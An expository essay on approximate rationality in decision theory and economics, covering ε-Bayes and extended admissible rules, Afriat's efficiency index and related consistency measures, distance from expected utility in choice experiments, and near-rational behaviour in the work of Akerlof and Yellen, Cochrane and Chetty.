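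An ε-Bayes rule may also be far from every exactly Bayes rule. Suppose taking nothing pays 0, and the alternative pays 1 in rain and 100 in dry weather. Taking nothing is 1-Bayes under a prior that makes rain certain, but the alternative is the only exactly Bayes option, and it pays 100 more in dry weather. The stability results for independence and additivity bound the error on every lottery or event. Here the bound applies only to the expected payoff under one prior, which may assign probability zero to the states where the two options differ most.

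### Infinitely many states

Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on. A rule has payoff 0 in every state, and its only alternative has payoff 1/n in state n. The alternative is better in every state, but the guaranteed improvement is zero because 1/n can be arbitrarily small. The original rule is not Bayes, because the alternative has a positive expected payoff under every prior. Yet it is ε-Bayes for every positive ε, since a prior can put all its weight on a state where 1/n is below ε. Duanmu and Roy call a rule extended admissible if it is ε-admissible for every positive ε. The original rule meets this definition even though the alternative dominates it.

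Some problems have no undominated rules. If an agent may choose any loss greater than 0 and at most 1, every choice is dominated by one half as large. But any choice of at most 0.01 is 0.01-admissible, so nearly undominated rules still exist.

When there are infinitely many rules and states, the equality between guaranteed improvement and smallest regret can fail completely. Suppose an opponent has written down a whole number. The agent can pass, for a payoff of 0, or name a number, winning 1 if it is larger than the opponent's and losing 1 otherwise. Any way of naming numbers, random or not, almost always loses if the opponent's number is large enough, so passing is undominated. But under any ordinary prior, the agent can name a number that is almost certain to win. Passing therefore has a regret of 1 under every such prior, although its guaranteed improvement is zero.

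In Stein's best-known example, a statistician measures ten unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of the ten estimates. The usual rule, which estimates each quantity by its measurement, has a risk of 10 whatever the true values are. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein 1956) showed that when there are at least three quantities, some other rule has lower risk in every state. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein) gives such a rule, which multiplies each of the p measurements by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements.

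For ten quantities, the risk of James and Stein's rule is 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises towards 10 as they move away from zero. Its improvement over the usual rule is about 0.6 when the squares of the true values sum to 100, and about 0.006 when they sum to 10,000. No other rule guarantees a fixed improvement either. If the prior for each quantity is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation k, the usual rule has a regret of 10/(k² + 1). When k is 100, this is about 0.001, so no rule can be better by more than that in every state. Since k can be as large as we like, the usual rule is extended admissible even though it is dominated.

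If the squares of the true values are known to sum to at most 100, James and Stein's rule is better than the usual rule by at least 0.6 in every remaining state. The usual rule then has a regret of at least 0.6 under every prior, so it is no longer extended admissible.

Duanmu and Roy prove that an extended admissible rule is exactly Bayes under an ordinary prior if the set of states is compact and every rule's risk varies continuously with the state. For states described by a list of numbers, compact means bounded and including all boundary points. In the example with payoffs of 1/n, we can make the set of states compact by adding a state at infinity, in which both rules have a payoff of zero. The dominated rule is then exactly Bayes for an agent who is certain of that state and so gives probability zero to every state in which the rule does worse than the other.

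Continuity is necessary too. One of Duanmu and Roy's examples amounts to estimating a coin's chance of heads from a single toss, with squared error as the loss, when the chance is greater than 0 and at most 1. Always guessing 0 is admissible, because every other rule does worse when the chance is small enough. But it is not Bayes, because the best guess under any prior is an average of positive numbers, and so is positive. Duanmu and Roy make the set of states compact by using the label 0 for a coin that always lands heads. The risk then jumps at 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

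### Priors with infinitesimal probabilities

Nonstandard analysis adds infinite numbers and infinitesimals to the real numbers, where infinitesimals are positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. Duanmu and Roy allow priors to use both, so they don't need to assume compactness or continuity. When risks are finite, a rule is extended admissible if and only if, under some nonstandard prior, its expected loss is within an infinitesimal of the best.

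In the example with payoffs of 1/n, a suitable prior puts all its weight on an infinite number N, which makes the regret 1/N. In the number-naming game, the same prior makes passing optimal among ordinary rules, because every ordinary number loses to N. The theorem needs this restriction to ordinary rules because naming N + 1 would win.

Heath and Sudderth's *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* had earlier reached a similar result without infinitesimals. If losses are bounded, a rule is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes under some finitely additive prior, the kind of prior that Savage's theorem provides. Such a prior can give each whole number probability 0 while giving the set of all whole numbers probability 1. Under such a prior, any number the agent names in the number-naming game is certain to lose. *What finite additivity can add to decision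 theory* uses the same kind of prior to prove a minimax theorem that needs only a lower bound on losses.

Some dominated rules are extended admissible, so these theorems don't rule out dominated rules whose avoidable risk shrinks to zero across the states. To rule them out, we have to compare the regret with the prior probability of each state, as in Stein's condition. When the states form a continuum and risks are continuous, we can use the probability of a short interval instead of a single state.

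When the statistician measures only one quantity, the regret of the usual rule under the normal prior with standard deviation k shrinks like 1/k² as k grows, while the probability of any fixed interval shrinks only like 1/k. The regret becomes negligible relative to that probability, which proves that the usual rule is admissible. Statisticians call this argument Blyth's method. With two quantities, the regret and the probability of a small region both shrink like 1/k², so these priors are not enough. James and Stein prove admissibility in this case with priors that involve logarithms. With three or more, the probability shrinks faster than the regret, and no other priors can work because the usual rule is dominated.

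Duanmu and colleagues extend both Stein's condition and Blyth's method to nonstandard priors. They prove that if the available rules include all mixtures, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes among ordinary rules under a nonstandard prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. The option (1, 0) on the circle is Bayes under a prior that gives dry weather an infinitesimal probability, because any ordinary move along the circle loses a real amount in rain and gains only an infinitesimal amount on average from dry weather.

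## Buyers whose choices are nearly consistent

The theorems on sure loss and dominance assume we know what each outcome is worth to the agent. Afriat's theorem needs only purchases and prices. If the purchases satisfy GARP, which forbids cycles of revealed preference, some utility function fits them all. Most real lists of purchases violate GARP, and Afriat's efficiency index measures how large the violations are as a share of the budget. A score of 0.9 means some utility function fits the purchases if we allow for the buyer wasting up to about 10% of the budget each time.

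Getting a high score is much easier than coming close to maximising expected utility. In the three large experiments that Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) analyse in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, about a fifth of the subjects had a perfect score, but only five of the 3,724 chose exactly as a risk-averse expected utility maximiser would.

### Shrinking the budget

Suppose a shopper buys four apples and two pears in a week when apples cost $2 and pears $1. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and four pears. Each basket costs $10, and each time the other basket would have cost $8. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket with more apples, and the second reveals the opposite preference, so the shopper violates GARP.

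In 1973 Afriat proposed ignoring comparisons in which the buyer could have saved only a little. Choose a fraction c, and count basket xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ c pₜ·xₜ,

so that xₛ would have fitted into a budget of c times what the buyer spent. The efficiency index is the largest c at which no contradictions remain. For the shopper, a c of 0.9 leaves a budget of $9, which still covers the $8 basket in both weeks, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the other basket only just fits. Each basket is then at least as good as the other, but neither is strictly better, and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8.

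A computer can find the index for a long list of purchases by trying a value of c, checking for cycles, and raising or lowering c accordingly. Comparing purchases in pairs isn't enough, because a cycle can involve any number of them. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) forbids only contradictions between two purchases. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that a buyer can satisfy WARP by maximising preferences that are not transitive, and such preferences may have no utility function.

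A score of 1 does not guarantee that GARP holds. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 when one of the comparisons in a cycle is an exact tie. Suppose that in the second week the shopper buys three apples and four pears for $11. In the first week this basket would have cost exactly $10, the same as the basket the shopper bought that week. The purchases violate GARP, because the first basket would have cost only $8 in the second week. But any c below 1 removes the tied comparison and breaks the cycle. The index is the upper limit of the values of c that leave no violation, so it equals 1.

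### What the index implies about utility

For exact GARP, Afriat's theorem constructs a utility function from numbers uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase. The same construction works with a shrunken budget if we replace xₜ by c xₜ in the inequalities. For the shopper, it makes the utility of a basket the lower of its costs in the two weeks. Both purchases have a utility of 8, so in either week, no basket that costs $8 or less has a higher utility than the one the shopper bought.

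Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* how to interpret this as waste. A utility function rationalises a purchase if no basket that costs the same or less is better. It cost-rationalises the purchase if no cheaper basket is as good. These two conditions are equivalent if the utility function is continuous and the buyer can always do slightly better by spending slightly more. They remain equivalent if we allow the same fraction of waste in both. Suppose no basket costing at most 80% of what the buyer spent is better than the purchase. Then no basket costing less than 80% can be as good, because the buyer could add a little to it and get something better within the 80%. The converse works in the same way, by removing a little from a basket instead of adding to it.

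An index of 0.9 therefore means that, under some continuous, strictly increasing utility function, the buyer could never have saved noticeably more than 10% on any purchase without ending up worse off. It also means that, under every continuous, strictly increasing utility function, the buyer could have saved about 10% or more on at least one purchase without ending up worse off. For the shopper, the figure is 20%, and the second claim is easy to check. Whatever the shopper's tastes, one of the two baskets is at least as good as the other. In the week when the shopper bought the other basket, the one that was at least as good cost $2 less.

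This makes the index suitable for grocery data, where no one sets the shopper's food budget. A sensible shopper would still try to get the same satisfaction for less money, to have more left for other things. In a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the budget, an index of 0.9 means that the experimenter could have cut the budget by about 10% in at least one round without making the subject worse off.

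The index doesn't count money a buyer could have saved by buying things at a different time. Polisson and Quah give an example that amounts to buying one apple and one pear in a week when each costs $1, and two of each the next week when each costs $2, for a total of $10. Swapping the two purchases would have cost only $8. But these purchases satisfy GARP, and there may be nothing wrong with them, since the buyer might have wanted more fruit in the second week for a holiday.

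Polisson and Quah's result formally connects almost satisfying an axiom with being near something that satisfies it, with a stability constant of 1, although Chambers and Echenique write that the literature on Afriat's index and its relatives lacks such a connection. If the purchases satisfy GARP after we shrink the budgets by 10%, the waste is at most 10%, however many goods and purchases there are. As with sure loss, errors can't accumulate, because the relaxed condition covers cycles of every length. However, the buyer is near a utility maximiser only in terms of money, and the purchases themselves can be far from those of any consistent buyer.

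For example, suppose apples cost $1.01 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $10.10 on ten apples. When the prices are reversed, the shopper buys ten pears. The other basket would have cost $10 each time, so the index is 0.99. Yet the shopper bought only the more expensive fruit both times, and we would have to replace about half of one basket to make the purchases consistent. A shopper who hardly cares which fruit to eat could shop this way and lose only ten cents a week.

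### Other ways to measure the contradictions

Afriat's index uses the same fraction for every budget, so a single bad purchase can determine the score. Hal Varian (1990) proposed a separate fraction for each purchase. For the apple-and-pear shopper, we can leave the first budget alone and shrink only the second, to just under $8, which gives an average fraction of 0.9. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, report the highest average that removes all contradictions. Others report the lowest fraction, which is 0.8 for the shopper.

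In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed counting purchases instead of money. Their index is the size of the largest consistent subset of the purchases, which for the shopper is one out of two. It treats a contradiction involving one cent the same as a contradiction involving half the budget. Finding the largest consistent subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list of purchases.

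The money pump index, by Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum (2011), is the share of a buyer's spending that a trader could take as profit. A trader who could deal at both weeks' prices would buy the apple basket for $8 at the second week's prices and sell it to the shopper for $10 in the first week. They would also buy the pear basket for $8 at the first week's prices and sell it to the shopper for $10 in the second. The shopper would get the same baskets for the same $20, and the trader would keep $4, so the index is 0.2.

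The shopper may have wasted less than $4. A shopper who much prefers the apple basket was right to buy it in the first week and wasted only $2 in the second. The minimum cost index, by Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2016), is closer to this $2 figure. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes it as the lowest cost of breaking every cycle by discarding comparisons. Discarding either of the shopper's comparisons costs $2, or 10% of the $20.

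The money pump index can also be large when Afriat's index is perfect. In the example with the exact tie, the trader makes $2 on the first basket and $1 on the second. The total of $3 is 14% of the $21 spent.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three goods and three purchases.

| Purchase | Prices | Basket | Spending | Cost of the other baskets |
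| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 11 | 8 for basket 2, 15 for basket 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 9 | 7 for basket 1, 8 for basket 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 15 | 12 for basket 1, 13 for basket 2 |

Purchases 1 and 2 form a cycle, purchases 2 and 3 form another, and all three purchases form a third. A trader can extract 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the spending in these cycles, respectively, an average of about 19%. Every cycle includes purchase 2, so dropping that purchase or shrinking only its budget removes all the contradictions. The table compares the measures, with higher scores better for the first three and lower scores better for the last two.

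| Measure | Apple-and-pear shopper | Kader's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Varian's index (average) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Houtman and Maks's index | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Money pump index (average over cycles) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Minimum cost index | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The two buyers rank in opposite orders by Afriat's index and by the number of purchases kept. Afriat's index depends on the worst contradiction, which is slightly worse in Kader's example, while the other measures also depend on how many purchases are at fault.

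Averaging the money pump over all cycles is impractical for long lists of purchases. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, and computing the exact average is NP-hard. Researchers have therefore looked only at short cycles or at the best and worst ones. Kader instead puts the n purchases in a random order and examines a small set of (n − 1)² cycles, from which all the others can be built by adding and subtracting. Repeating this with many random orders, and giving more weight to cycles that turn up rarely, produces an estimate that converges to the true average. Kader applied the method to supermarket scanner data on 396 households that violated GARP. The results were close to those that Echenique, Lee and Shum had obtained from cycles of at most four purchases, so leaving out longer cycles had little effect on their results.

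### How easy is the test to pass?

A high consistency score means little if almost anyone would get one. Suppose someone's income doubles every year while prices stay the same. Each year's basket costs more than the previous year's entire budget, so no earlier purchase can contradict a later one, and this person satisfies GARP whatever they buy. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) shows how to write each comparison in terms of budget shares and prices relative to the budget. A test can detect contradictions only if these relative prices change enough for the budget lines to cross.

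Stephen Bronars (1987) suggested measuring the power of a test by how often random choosers fail it. For the apple-and-pear shopper, the two budget lines cross at three and a third of each fruit. A point chosen at random on either line has a one in three chance of falling inside the other budget. A contradiction requires this to happen on both lines, so only one random chooser in nine fails. Passing this test would therefore be weak evidence of consistent tastes, although failing it would still show a real contradiction.

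*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) used a much more powerful test on 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each subject saw 25 budget lines, one at a time, and clicked on each line to divide points between a blue and a red account. The slope of the line set the price of blue points in terms of red ones. The computer drew the lines at random, but every line let the subject put 50 or more points in at least one account and no more than 100 in either. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts, with equal chances, and the subject received €0.25 for every point in that account.

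Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers. All of them violated GARP, and their average efficiency index was 0.659. The human subjects averaged 0.881, and more than half scored above 0.925, which only about 5% of the random choosers did.

| Measure | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.676 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
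| Varian's index (lowest fraction) | 0.330 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.736 |
| Houtman and Maks: choices kept, out of 25 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 22.4 |

Of the 1,182 subjects, 269 had no violations, and 534 scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested. There is no natural cut-off, which is one reason to compare people with random choosers instead. For half the subjects, dropping at most two choices makes the remaining choices consistent.

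Subjects under 35 averaged 0.920 and those over 64 averaged 0.843. People with more education or higher incomes also scored higher. Students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though it used 50 budget lines, which makes consistency harder.

Consistency scores also correlate with wealth. Choi and colleagues studied 517 households and found that when the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had about 18% more wealth than others with similar incomes, education and family structure. The estimate ranged from 15% to 19% depending on the specification, and controlling for past income hardly changed it. The experiment did not change anyone's consistency, so it cannot show that consistency makes people richer. But the correlation suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at the experimental task.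 Researchers have since given language models similar tests.

### Consistent choices that waste money

Someone who puts every point in the blue account, whatever the prices, has a perfect efficiency index, because their choices maximise a simple utility function, the number of blue points. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points cost more than red ones, putting everything in the red account would give the same chance of a larger prize. An expected utility maximiser who prefers more money would therefore never put everything in the blue account at those prices.

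Choi and colleagues test for this by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the two colours swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay out, so the colours shouldn't matter, and a choice that puts more points in the more expensive account is inconsistent with its mirror image. Adding the mirror images lowers the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

Echenique and colleagues measure the distance from expected utility more directly. Suppose the accounts have probabilities μ₁ and μ₂ and prices p₁ and p₂, and a risk-averse person puts x₁ and x₂ points in them. At the best choice, provided that the person puts something in both accounts, moving a little money from one to the other makes no difference. So

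μ₁u′(x₁) / μ₂u′(x₂) = p₁/p₂,

where u′(x) is the value of one more point to someone who has x. Risk aversion means that this value never rises as x grows. If the accounts are equally likely, the person therefore never puts more points in the dearer one. Shrinking the budget can't repair a violation, because it leaves p₁/p₂ unchanged. We have to change the slope of the budget line, or something with the same effect.

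Echenique and colleagues allow the person to have different beliefs in each round. The number e limits how far the believed odds in any round can be from the true ones:

1/(1 + e) ≤ (believed μ₁/μ₂) / (true μ₁/μ₂) ≤ 1 + e.

Their measure is the smallest e for which some risk-averse expected utility function fits all the choices. It is zero for an exact expected utility maximiser.

Suppose the apples and pears in the earlier example are points in two equally likely accounts. In the first round, the shopper puts four points in an account that costs 2 per point and two in an account that costs 1. For this to be optimal, the shopper must believe that the more expensive account is at least twice as likely as the other, so e is at least 1. An e of exactly 1 is enough, because at odds of two to one favouring the more expensive account, someone who cares only about the average payoff finds every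 way of spending the whole budget equally good. The second round is the same with the accounts swapped.

Echenique and colleagues prove that the smallest e is the same whether we attribute the errors to beliefs, utilities or prices, as long as we use only one of them at a time. This is because doubling the odds of an account has the same effect on the equation as doubling the value of the points in it or halving its relative price.

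They also characterise e by a condition on the choices alone. The adjusted price of a payment is the price of its account divided by the account's probability. The condition applies to every list of pairs of payments in which the first payment in each pair is larger than the second and each round supplies as many first payments as second ones. Each pair has a ratio, which is the first payment's adjusted price divided by the second's, and the condition limits the product of these ratios. If the person maximises expected utility, the product is at most 1, because an extra point is worth no more to someone who already has more points, and the terms that depend on each round's budget cancel. If the person's beliefs can be off by e, the product can be as large as (1 + e)ᵐ, where m is the number of belief ratios that do not cancel. Conversely, if every such list satisfies this limit, some expected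 utility function fits the choices with errors of at most e.

When the probabilities are unknown, there are no true odds to compare with, so Echenique and colleagues limit how much the believed odds can differ between rounds. In the example, the odds must shift from two to one in favour of the first account to two to one against it, a fourfold change, so e is 3.

### Three experiments

Echenique and colleagues applied their measure to the Dutch data and to two American experiments with the same task, by Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) and by Carvalho and Dan Silverman (2019). The figures for e exclude the five subjects whose choices fit expected utility exactly.

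| | Choi and colleagues | Carvalho, Meier and Wang | Carvalho and Silverman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | 1,182 | 1,119 | 1,423 |
| Subjects with an efficiency index of 1 | 270 | 207 | 313 |
| Median e | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.09 |
| Mean e | 3.03 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Choices with more points in the dearer account | 34% | 32% | 24% |
| The same, for subjects with an index of 1 | 36% | 31% | 22% |

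A median e of 2.73 is large. It means that in at least one round, a typical Dutch subject chose as if the odds of one account were 3.73 times the true odds, equivalent to treating a fair coin as having a 79% chance of landing on one side.

The 790 subjects with a perfect efficiency index put more points in the more expensive account about as often as everyone else did. When one account costs twice as much as the other, someone who clicks at random on the line does this a third of the time. The values of e also vary as widely among these subjects as in the whole sample. Consistency with some utility function is therefore poor evidence that a person handles risk as the standard theory requires.

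The two measures are only loosely related. Their rank correlation is −0.18 in the Dutch data and −0.11 and −0.35 in the American data. A negative correlation means that people with a higher efficiency index tend to be closer to expected utility. Younger people, employed people and people who did better on cognitive tests had a lower e on average. These patterns remained when Echenique and colleagues dropped each subject's one or two worst choices.

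They also asked whether people might be maximising expected utility but misreading the prices. The answer depends heavily on how much misreading one considers plausible. Under their strictest assumption, they could reject expected utility for at most 30% of the Dutch subjects and for 11% and 21% of the American ones. But failing to reject a theory is not evidence for it when the assumed errors are large enough to account for most violations.

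### Errors in slope and errors in money

Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen (2023) independently developed a similar measure. For expected utility or other kinds of utility function, they measure how far a buyer's choices are from satisfying first-order conditions, which are equations like the one above that hold when no small change to a choice would improve it. According to Echenique and colleagues, de Clippel and Rozen's index for risk-averse expected utility equals e/(1 + e), so it runs from 0 to 1 and always ranks people in the same order as e. For the apple-and-pear shopper, e is 1 and the index is 1/2, which means that the relative price of the more expensive account must fall by half to make the choice optimal. On this scale, the Dutch median of 2.73 becomes 0.73.

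Chambers and Echenique distinguish both measures from their own theorems about approximate independence. The theorems start from an axiom and apply to an agent's preferences over all lotteries, while the measures start from a finite list of choices and the conditions a particular theory imposes on them.

Measures based on slopes can give a bad score to someone who loses almost nothing. Suppose one account costs 4.6 times as much as the other, and the budget would buy 100 points in the cheaper one. A very cautious person aims for an equal split, which is about 17.9 points in each account, but clicks slightly to one side and gets 18 points in the more expensive account and 17.2 in the cheaper one. The slip loses the person about a quarter of a point on average, but e is at least 3.6 because the more expensive account has more points. The problem also arises in the data of Carvalho, Meier and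 Wang, where 172 subjects have the same e of 3.59, which comes from a single budget line with this price ratio.

The opposite can happen when prices are nearly equal. If the shopper who bought only the more expensive fruit, at $1.01 rather than $1, had been choosing between two equally likely accounts, e would be only 0.01. The prices in an experiment limit how large e can be, so Echenique and colleagues warn against comparing e across studies with different budgets.

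Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou (2020) measure the distance from expected utility in money instead. They shrink the budgets, as Afriat did, until some expected utility function fits, without requiring that function to be risk averse. In the data of Carvalho, Meier and Wang, the median of this stricter index is 0.730, compared with 0.889 for Afriat's. For the median subject, a utility function of any kind fits if we allow about 11% waste, but an expected utility function fits only if we allow about 27%.

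This index and e usually rank subjects' closeness to expected utility the same way, but not always. One subject in the same data chose a nearly equal split in every round, often with slightly more in the more expensive account. This person scores a perfect 1 on the stricter index but has a large e. Other subjects have a low e because they bought less of an account when its price rose, but they score badly on the stricter index.

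## What a small loss from optimal choice hides about preferences

The cautious subject who clicked slightly to one side of an equal split lost about a quarter of a point, yet was far from expected utility by a measure based on slopes. This can happen because utility is nearly flat around its highest point, so people can choose far from their best option and lose very little. For the same reason, an observer can't infer exactly what someone wanted from the fact that their loss was small.

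Suppose someone whose ideal temperature is a degrees sets a thermostat to x degrees, and the discomfort costs them (x − a)² cents an hour. Being one degree off costs 1 cent an hour. If they tolerate losses of up to 1 cent an hour and set the thermostat to 21, their ideal could be anything from 20 to 22.

More generally, suppose utility near its peak is −(k/2)(x − a)², where k measures how sharply utility falls away from the ideal. If the loss is at most ε, then (k/2)(x − a)² ≤ ε, and so

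|x − a| ≤ √(2ε/k).

The thermostat has k = 2, so a loss of 0.01 permits a deviation of 0.1, and a loss of 0.0001 permits a deviation of 0.01. Locating the ideal ten times as precisely requires a loss a hundred times smaller. Near any smooth, rounded peak, the permitted deviation is also approximately proportional to the square root of the loss, because the slope at the peak is zero and the loss grows with the square of the distance.

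The observer also has to know k. For someone who hardly notices the temperature, k might be 0.02, and a tolerance of 1 cent would allow a setting 10 degrees from the ideal.

If we only want to set the thermostat for this person, the uncertainty does little harm, because copying their setting of 21 costs them at most 1 cent an hour. But if an illness made them a hundred times as sensitive to temperature without changing their ideal temperature, the same setting could cost them a dollar an hour.

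### Small private losses with large effects

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used this flatness to explain how changes in the money supply could affect employment. In their model, some firms are slow to adjust wages and prices when the money supply changes. Each of these firms loses very little by the delay, but the effect on output and employment is large. Akerlof and Yellen called the firms' behaviour near-rational.

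A simplified example with one firm shows why. The firm has no production costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of $p, so its best price is $50. Demand then falls to 90 − p. The best price is now $45, at which the firm would sell 45 units for a profit of $2,025. If it keeps the old price, it sells 40 units for a profit of $2,000. Its profit is only 1.2% below the maximum, but its sales are 11% lower than they would be at $45. If demand had fallen by one unit instead of ten, the lost profit would have been a hundred times smaller, but the lost sales only ten times smaller.

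The firm's loss also doesn't include what its customers lose. The higher price costs them $212.50, more than eight times the firm's loss. So even if we know that a choice is nearly optimal for the person making it, we know little about how much it harms others.

*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets. In a fully classical economy, a change in demand affects only prices, but it also affects output if some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises.

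Whether such errors matter in aggregate depends on whether they cancel out. In *The Social Cost of Near-Rational Investment* (Hassan and Mertens, 2011), households make small, correlated errors, so share prices carry less information. This can greatly reduce welfare even though the market looks efficient. Errors seem to have cancelled out in the shopping data studied in *Satisficing, Aggregation, and Quasilinear Utility* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2018). Every individual in the data was a satisficer, someone who settles for a good enough option, but their combined purchases were consistent with exact maximisation.

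### Tests that depend on a few cents

According to the permanent income theory of consumption, people base their spending on the income they expect over their lifetimes. They should therefore adjust their spending when they learn about a pay rise, not when the money arrives. Economists have tested this prediction on national data and often rejected it.

Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated what consumers would lose by ignoring the theory of intertemporal allocation and spending exactly their income each period. In the settings that popular tests assume, the loss was typically less than 10 cents to $1 a quarter. A rejection of the theory might therefore mean only that people don't bother to avoid such small losses. Cochrane concluded that the theory's predictions for aggregate data are not robust to small costs, such as the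 cost of getting information.

The amounts are small because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the swings in spending. For someone with logarithmic utility, swings of 2% above and below average spending cost about half of 0.02², or 0.02% of spending, which is $1 on spending of $5,000 a quarter. Swings of 20% would cost about $100. Cochrane's figures are for environments like those in aggregate tests, so they do not imply that a household with a very irregular income would lose only a dollar by spending its income as it arrived.

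Cochrane proposes treating the range of behaviour that loses only trivial utility as an "economic standard error" around a model's prediction. It measures how far behaviour might differ from the prediction because people have little reason to follow it exactly, whereas a statistical standard error measures how far an estimate might be off because of limited data.

### The range of possible elasticities

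*Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2009) turns this idea into a method for estimating preferences. An elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. The structural elasticity describes how people would respond if they always chose optimally. The observed elasticity can differ from it because people may not notice a price change or may find it costly to adjust. Chetty assumes only that these frictions cost people on average no more than a fraction δ of their spending on the good, and doesn't model them individually.

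If the structural elasticity is η and the best quantity is x*, average demand x satisfies approximately

|log x − log x*| ≤ √(2ηδ).

This is the square-root rule with k = 1/η. With an elasticity of 1 and a δ of 1%, demand can be about 14% above or below the optimum. We don't have to measure k separately, because people who respond strongly to prices also lose little from buying a slightly wrong amount. At the other extreme, someone who needs a fixed dose of a medicine has an elasticity of zero and can't deviate from the dose without a large loss.

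The observed response is smallest when people buy as little as the rule allows before a price rise and as much as it allows afterwards. It is largest when they do the reverse. The lowest and highest structural elasticities compatible with an observed elasticity η̂ are therefore the two solutions of

(η − η̂)² = 8ηδ/(Δ log p)²,

where Δ log p is the change in the logarithm of the price, which is roughly the percentage change. The table gives the range of structural elasticities for a δ of 1%.

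| Change in log price | If demand does not respond | If the observed elasticity is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 to 2.00 | 0.02 to 2.38 |
| 40% | 0 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.85 |
| 80% | 0 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.43 |

Large price changes are much more informative than small ones. Doubling the price change divides the upper limit in the middle column by four, so the limit falls even if people also tolerate twice the loss. Many studies of small price changes can reduce statistical error but do not remove this uncertainty. But any positive response proves that the structural elasticity is positive, since people with an elasticity of zero would never change what they buy.

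Chetty applies the method to how many hours people work when taxes change, using the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, one of the largest reforms of the American tax code. With a structural elasticity of 0.5, someone earning $100,000 would have had to earn another $13,000 to reach their new optimum, but would have gained only $1,000 a year after allowing for the extra work. Finding that work could easily cost more than that. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500 a year by ignoring the reform, and studies of the reform did find short-run responses only among top earners.

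Fifteen elasticity estimates from studies of working hours and taxable income, excluding studies of top earners only, average 0.15. Each is compatible with a range of structural elasticities. If the structural elasticity is the same in every study, it must lie in all fifteen ranges. With a δ of 1%, it must therefore be between 0.28 and 0.54, or between 0.23 and 0.61 after allowing for sampling error. With a δ of 5%, the range without sampling error is 0.15 to 1.23.

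The smallest δ at which the ranges overlap is 0.5%, where their only common value is 0.33. This is Chetty's preferred estimate, more than twice the average observed elasticity. It also matches the average from comparisons between countries, where people have had longer to adjust to their tax systems.

The estimate of 0.33 is less certain than the range because only two of the studies determine it at the smallest δ, and the true δ may be larger. Both results also assume that the model of labour supply is correct apart from the frictions and that the original studies are unbiased. Chetty stresses that the method does not justify using a poor model.

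### Utility differences that remain certain

Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, show what purchases reveal when we don't know the shape of the utility function. They assume that a buyer values a basket x at u(x) dollars and tries to maximise u(x) minus its cost. Each choice may fall short of the maximum by up to ε, which is a sum of money, unlike Afriat's efficiency index. If the buyer chooses x at prices p, then for any other basket y,

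u(y) − u(x) ≤ p·(y − x) + ε.

In words, y can't be worth more than its extra cost plus ε, or the buyer would not have settled for x.

Suppose a shopper buys two apples and three pears when apples cost $2 and pears cost $1. The next week they each cost $1, and the shopper buys eight apples and one pear. At the second week's prices, the second basket costs $4 more than the first, so it must be worth at least $4 − ε more to the shopper. At the first week's prices, it would have cost $10 more, so it is worth at most $10 + ε more. If ε is $1, the second basket is worth between $3 and $11 more than the first. As long as ε is below $4, the shopper certainly prefers the second basket.

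We can apply the same method to the shopper in the previous section who bought four apples and two pears one week and the reverse the next. Each basket cost $2 more than the other would have that week, so each must be worth at least $2 − ε more than the other. Both conditions can hold only if ε is at least $2. If ε is exactly $2, the baskets are equally good, and if it is $3, their values differ by at most $1. Inconsistent choices can therefore determine a utility difference exactly if ε is as small as those choices allow.

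When there are more than two purchases, we can link baskets in a chain of comparisons, but each link adds another ε to the bound. Allen and Rehbeck use linear programming to find the tightest bounds. A basket that the shopper never bought is harder to value. It can't be extremely good, because then the shopper would have bought it, but it could be arbitrarily bad. Assuming that utility is continuous or concave can help.

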